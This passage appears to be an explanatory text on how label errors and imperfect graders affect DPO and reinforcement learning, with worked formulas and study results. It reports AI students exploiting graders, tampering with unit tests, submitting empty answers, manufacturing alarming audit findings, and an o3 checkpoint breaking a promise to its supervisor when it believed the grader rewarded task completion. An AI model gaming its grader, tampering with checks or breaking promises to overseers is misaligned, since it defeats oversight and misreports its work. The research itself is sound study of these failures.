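A developer can train a separate reward model with this loss and use it as the grader in RL. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips that step and trains the language model itself, using the score

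r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the student's probability of writing reply y, π₀(y) is the starting model's, and β is a positive constant. The student lowers the loss by making preferred replies more likely than they were at the start, and rejected ones less likely.

Suppose the supervisor reverses a random share ε of the comparisons. If it would otherwise prefer A with probability p, its labels favor A with probability

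ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If the grader flips each label with probability ε = 0.2, a reply that should be preferred 90% of the time is labeled better only 74% of the time, and the best-fitting score difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The better reply still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss for a known flip rate. Let L be the loss on the pair as labeled and L′ the loss on the same pair reversed. Then

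corrected loss = ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

For ε = 0.2 this is 1.33L − 0.33L′. If the student gives the better reply a probability of 0.9, the losses are:

| Label | Share of pairs | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 0.11 | −0.63 |
| Reversed | 20% | 2.30 | 3.04 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.11 |

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that correct labels would give, so it keeps pulling the student toward the better reply. The ordinary loss would pull the student back toward 0.8, as in the invoice example.

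The price is a noisier signal. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that the shortfall from the best possible student is at most of the order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. The number of pairs needed therefore grows with ε just as it does for ordinary labels with random errors. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels contain no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

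The correction also depends on errors averaging out over many pairs. On a single reversed pair in the example, the correction strengthens the pull toward the wrong reply from 0.9 to 1.23. A student that can memorize pairs can lower the corrected loss without limit, because −εL′ keeps falling as the student grows more certain of each label. Training with the corrected loss therefore still needs to stop before the student memorizes the pairs.

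### When errors depend on the replies

A single flip rate describes a supervisor's errors only if they are random. Suppose the developer corrects for an average rate of ε, but the rate for one kind of pair is e. When the student is undecided, the average pull toward the better reply, as a multiple of the pull from correct labels, is 1 − 2e with the ordinary loss and (1 − 2e) / (1 − 2ε) with the corrected one. For ε = 0.2:

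| Error rate for this kind of pair | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.6 | −1.0 |

The correction strengthens each push on the student without changing its direction. If the supervisor picks the longer reply in 80% of the pairs where the shorter one is better, the corrected loss pushes the student toward the longer replies as hard as correct labels would have pushed it toward the shorter ones.

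A developer who knew the error rate for each kind of pair could fix this. With ε = 0.8 for those pairs, the same formula effectively reverses their labels. But estimating those rates requires pairs that experts have checked, and the developer must first work out which kinds of pair to separate.

### The measured cost of reversed preferences

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the damage from randomly flipped preference labels by comparing each student's replies with those of a student trained with DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean no damage. Ordinary DPO won 45.9% of comparisons with 10% of pairs flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. The paper's method, which gives less weight to pairs that look unreliable, won 53% to 55% at every flip rate.

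Undoing the flips alone is unlikely to make a student trained on flipped labels better than one trained on the originals. The original labels may also have contained mistakes or near-ties, and the weighting may have reduced their influence too. The weighting's corrections fell mainly on the flipped pairs, whereas a competing method spread its corrections evenly over all pairs.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) distinguishes reversed pairs from poor replies in the data. A smaller β made DPO more robust to poor replies, but DPO remained weak against reversed pairs. Both papers tested random flips. The low PGR on ChatGPT preference data in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments came from another model's errors, and a good result on random flips is weak evidence that a method can handle those.

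### How reinforcement learning changes the problem

One widely used RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the student answer the same question several times. The grader scores each answer, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the grader accepts one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. If the accepted answer is wrong, training reinforces it as strongly as it would a correct one.

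In supervised training, the share of wrong labels stays the same throughout. In RL it can grow. An answer that wins an undeserved reward becomes more likely, so the student produces it more often, and the grader rewards it again. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for the growth of any behavior under GRPO:

gain per batch = c × f × a

where f is the share of answers that show the behavior, a is their average advantage and c depends on the training settings. A trick that appears in 1% of answers with an advantage of 2 initially gains as much as a habit that appears in 20% with an advantage of 0.1. The gain increases as the trick spreads, until most answers contain it and it no longer scores above the group average. The report's team predicted how behaviors would change using both their frequency before RL and their advantage, and found this more accurate than frequency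 alone.

Training cannot amplify a grader's errors if they are random. When every wrong answer has the same chance of an undeserved reward, the model cannot learn a trick that raises that chance.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the difference in expected reward between a correct and a wrong answer is

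J = 1 − a − b

When both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as in the corrected preference loss. In one comparison on competition mathematics, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. A language model grading the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.50.

Rad and colleagues predict that learning slows in proportion as J falls, stops at J = 0 and reverses below that. Their coding experiments support the direction of this prediction, but wrong acceptances did more harm than wrong rejections. At J = 0.3, students scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

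Some students tolerate a lot of noise. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reversed the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of answers, and the score stayed within two points of the error-free result. When they reversed the rewards for 10% of individual answers, the score was 3.0 to 4.7 points below that result. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, although part of that loss may come from leaving out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update.

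Zhu and Kang got worse results when the errors were not random. They replaced correct answers in the grader's answer key with the student's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong and by 9.8 points with all of it wrong. A reward correction that works on random errors failed here, even when they supplied the true error rate. The grader was rewarding mistakes the student already tended to make, as a supervisor with the same misconceptions would.

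### Predictable errors as targets

Egashira and colleagues planted weaknesses in a grader for arithmetic problems. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the student's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The student did not exploit a weakness that worked only half the time. The damage was in line with the trick's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency, as the growth formula would suggest.

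Students also learn to exploit grader weaknesses that nobody planted. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model acting as grader tended to accept answers that merely began like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the student's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the student learned to submit empty answers. The grader's error rate before training would have given little warning of this, since few ordinary answers are empty.

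A grader can become less accurate simply because the model it is training changes. When a weak model graded medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger grader showed no such trend.

Students don't always learn to exploit a grader's predictable errors. Unit tests that accepted some faulty programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The faulty programs did not become more common over 800 steps, so the student had apparently found no general way to write faulty programs that the tests would accept. Wrong rejections usually do less harm, but they can also shape behavior. One student learned to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected answers in English.

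Models can pick up a trick from errors in supervised fine-tuning data, and RL can then amplify it, even if the errors are so rare that they would hardly matter in fine-tuning alone. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on written solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the models began cheating within 100 RL steps, and their true performance collapsed.

Rewards can be more robust when the grader compares outputs instead of scoring them individually. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a student model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. When the grader scored investigations individually, using either of two kinds of score, the student learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having the grader compare two investigations of the same target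 was more robust. Training still had to include some targets with nothing to find, or the student would have raised too many false alarms.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points using random rewards, compared with 29.1 points using correct rewards. J is 0 when rewards are random, so the student should have learned nothing from them.

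*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the apparent gain largely to the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so it had probably seen many of the problems in pretraining. Much of the gain also came from recovering accuracy that the model had lost because of the chat format around the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination fully explains the gains, and Gupta and Joshi note that it also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

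*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo2 checkpoint on random tokens instead of mathematics problems, with rewards decided by coin toss. When the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Contamination of the training questions can't explain the gain, since they contained no real problems. According to the paper, the model could already do the task, and some of the random updates made that ability easier to use.

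A rising score therefore doesn't show that a grader is accurate. A developer can check by training a second copy of the student with random rewards and comparing the two, preferably on problems written after the student's pretraining data were collected.

### Learning what the grader wants

Each trick described so far exploits one weakness in the grader. A capable student might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which would also let it exploit mistakes the grader has not yet made. This strategy resembles the rule "give the annotator's answer" from the discussion of student size.

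*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A student that declines to cheat on unit tests because it expects the grader to notice is seeking reward but not hacking, and its behavior doesn't show that it is seeking reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two motives. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain behavior and the developer's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will behave differently, each leaning toward what it believes the grader wants.

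They applied this to checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
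| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents. Its behavior changed because it believed honesty would earn the reward.

The team also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four checkpoints and on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the models sided with the grader more often as RL went on, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, the developer's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

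This is good evidence about one training run, but the result may not hold for others. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and the effect did not appear. Either Olmo 3's training didn't produce reward-seeking or the documents didn't change its beliefs effectively. Højmark and colleagues had warned that these explanations are hard to tell apart when the method is used on a new model, because they had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results.

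### Predicting which traits will spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, examines more generally why some traits become common during RL. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent. The aim is to find and change the pressure responsible for a bad trait, instead of training against the trait afterward.

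A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its small simulated RL problem, the change in a trait's average level in one step is exactly

change = Cov(w, s)

where s is the trait score of an answer and w is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. Suppose 20% of answers are boastful, and a step makes each of those 1.5 times as likely because they also happen to be correct more often. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the boastful share rises to 30% although the grader never rewarded boasting. When the simulation changed only which answers carried the trait, the reward followed the same course as before while the trait followed a different one. A developer can't tell from the reward curve which traits are spreading.

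The same reasoning suggests why varied training might favor reward-seeking. If training covers 100 kinds of task, 1% of the examples reinforce a trick that works on only one kind, while all of them could reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards, if that habit transfers between tasks.

### What early stopping and a penalty can do

Early stopping helps when true performance rises before it falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton called this pattern overoptimization in their 2023 work on learned reward models. The developer can't use the reward to decide when to stop. In one run that used the student's own majority answer as the answer key, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within some 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. The developer instead needs a trusted set, or a more accurate grader that isn't used in training. The developer must also check often, since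 the students that collapsed into empty answers did so within about 170 steps.

The other common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The student then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(student‖starting model)

If training reaches the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is again its probability under the starting model and r(y) its expected reward. The table applies this to two invented questions. The grader gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and to a trick that appears in 1% of the starting model's answers, and 0 to everything else.

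| Correct answers at the start | Penalty β | Correct after training | Trick after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 53% | 2% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 95% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 6% | 57% |

The penalty preserves the ratio between answers that earn the same reward. On the easier question, correct answers stay 30 times as common as the trick. On the hard one, the trick started out ten times as common as correct answers, so a weak penalty lets it take over, while a strong one keeps the student from learning much. This fits a finding in Gupta and Joshi's survey that students able to tamper with their grader do so most readily when honest rewards are scarce.

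A penalty also makes random errors more harmful, because they shrink the reward gap from 1 to J. With β = 0.2, a student that starts with 30% correct answers and has no trick available ends at 98% if the grader is always right, but at only 90% if J is 0.6, even with further training.

Better grading addresses the cause, though it may have to be frequent. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct grader on every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse took a correct grader on every second step, and even then the student kept using the trick. Another team fine-tuned a grader to reject the meaningless answers it had been accepting. This prevented all eight collapses seen with the original grader, but a new search still found strings that fooled the fine-tuned grader 9% to 31% of the time.

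A developer should therefore keep measuring the grader's errors on the student's current answers, especially the rewarded ones. If 10% of rewarded answers use a trick, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one that does. Reward-seeking is harder to catch this way, because a student that gives whatever answer it predicts the grader will reward will give good answers as long as it predicts the grader will recognize them as good.
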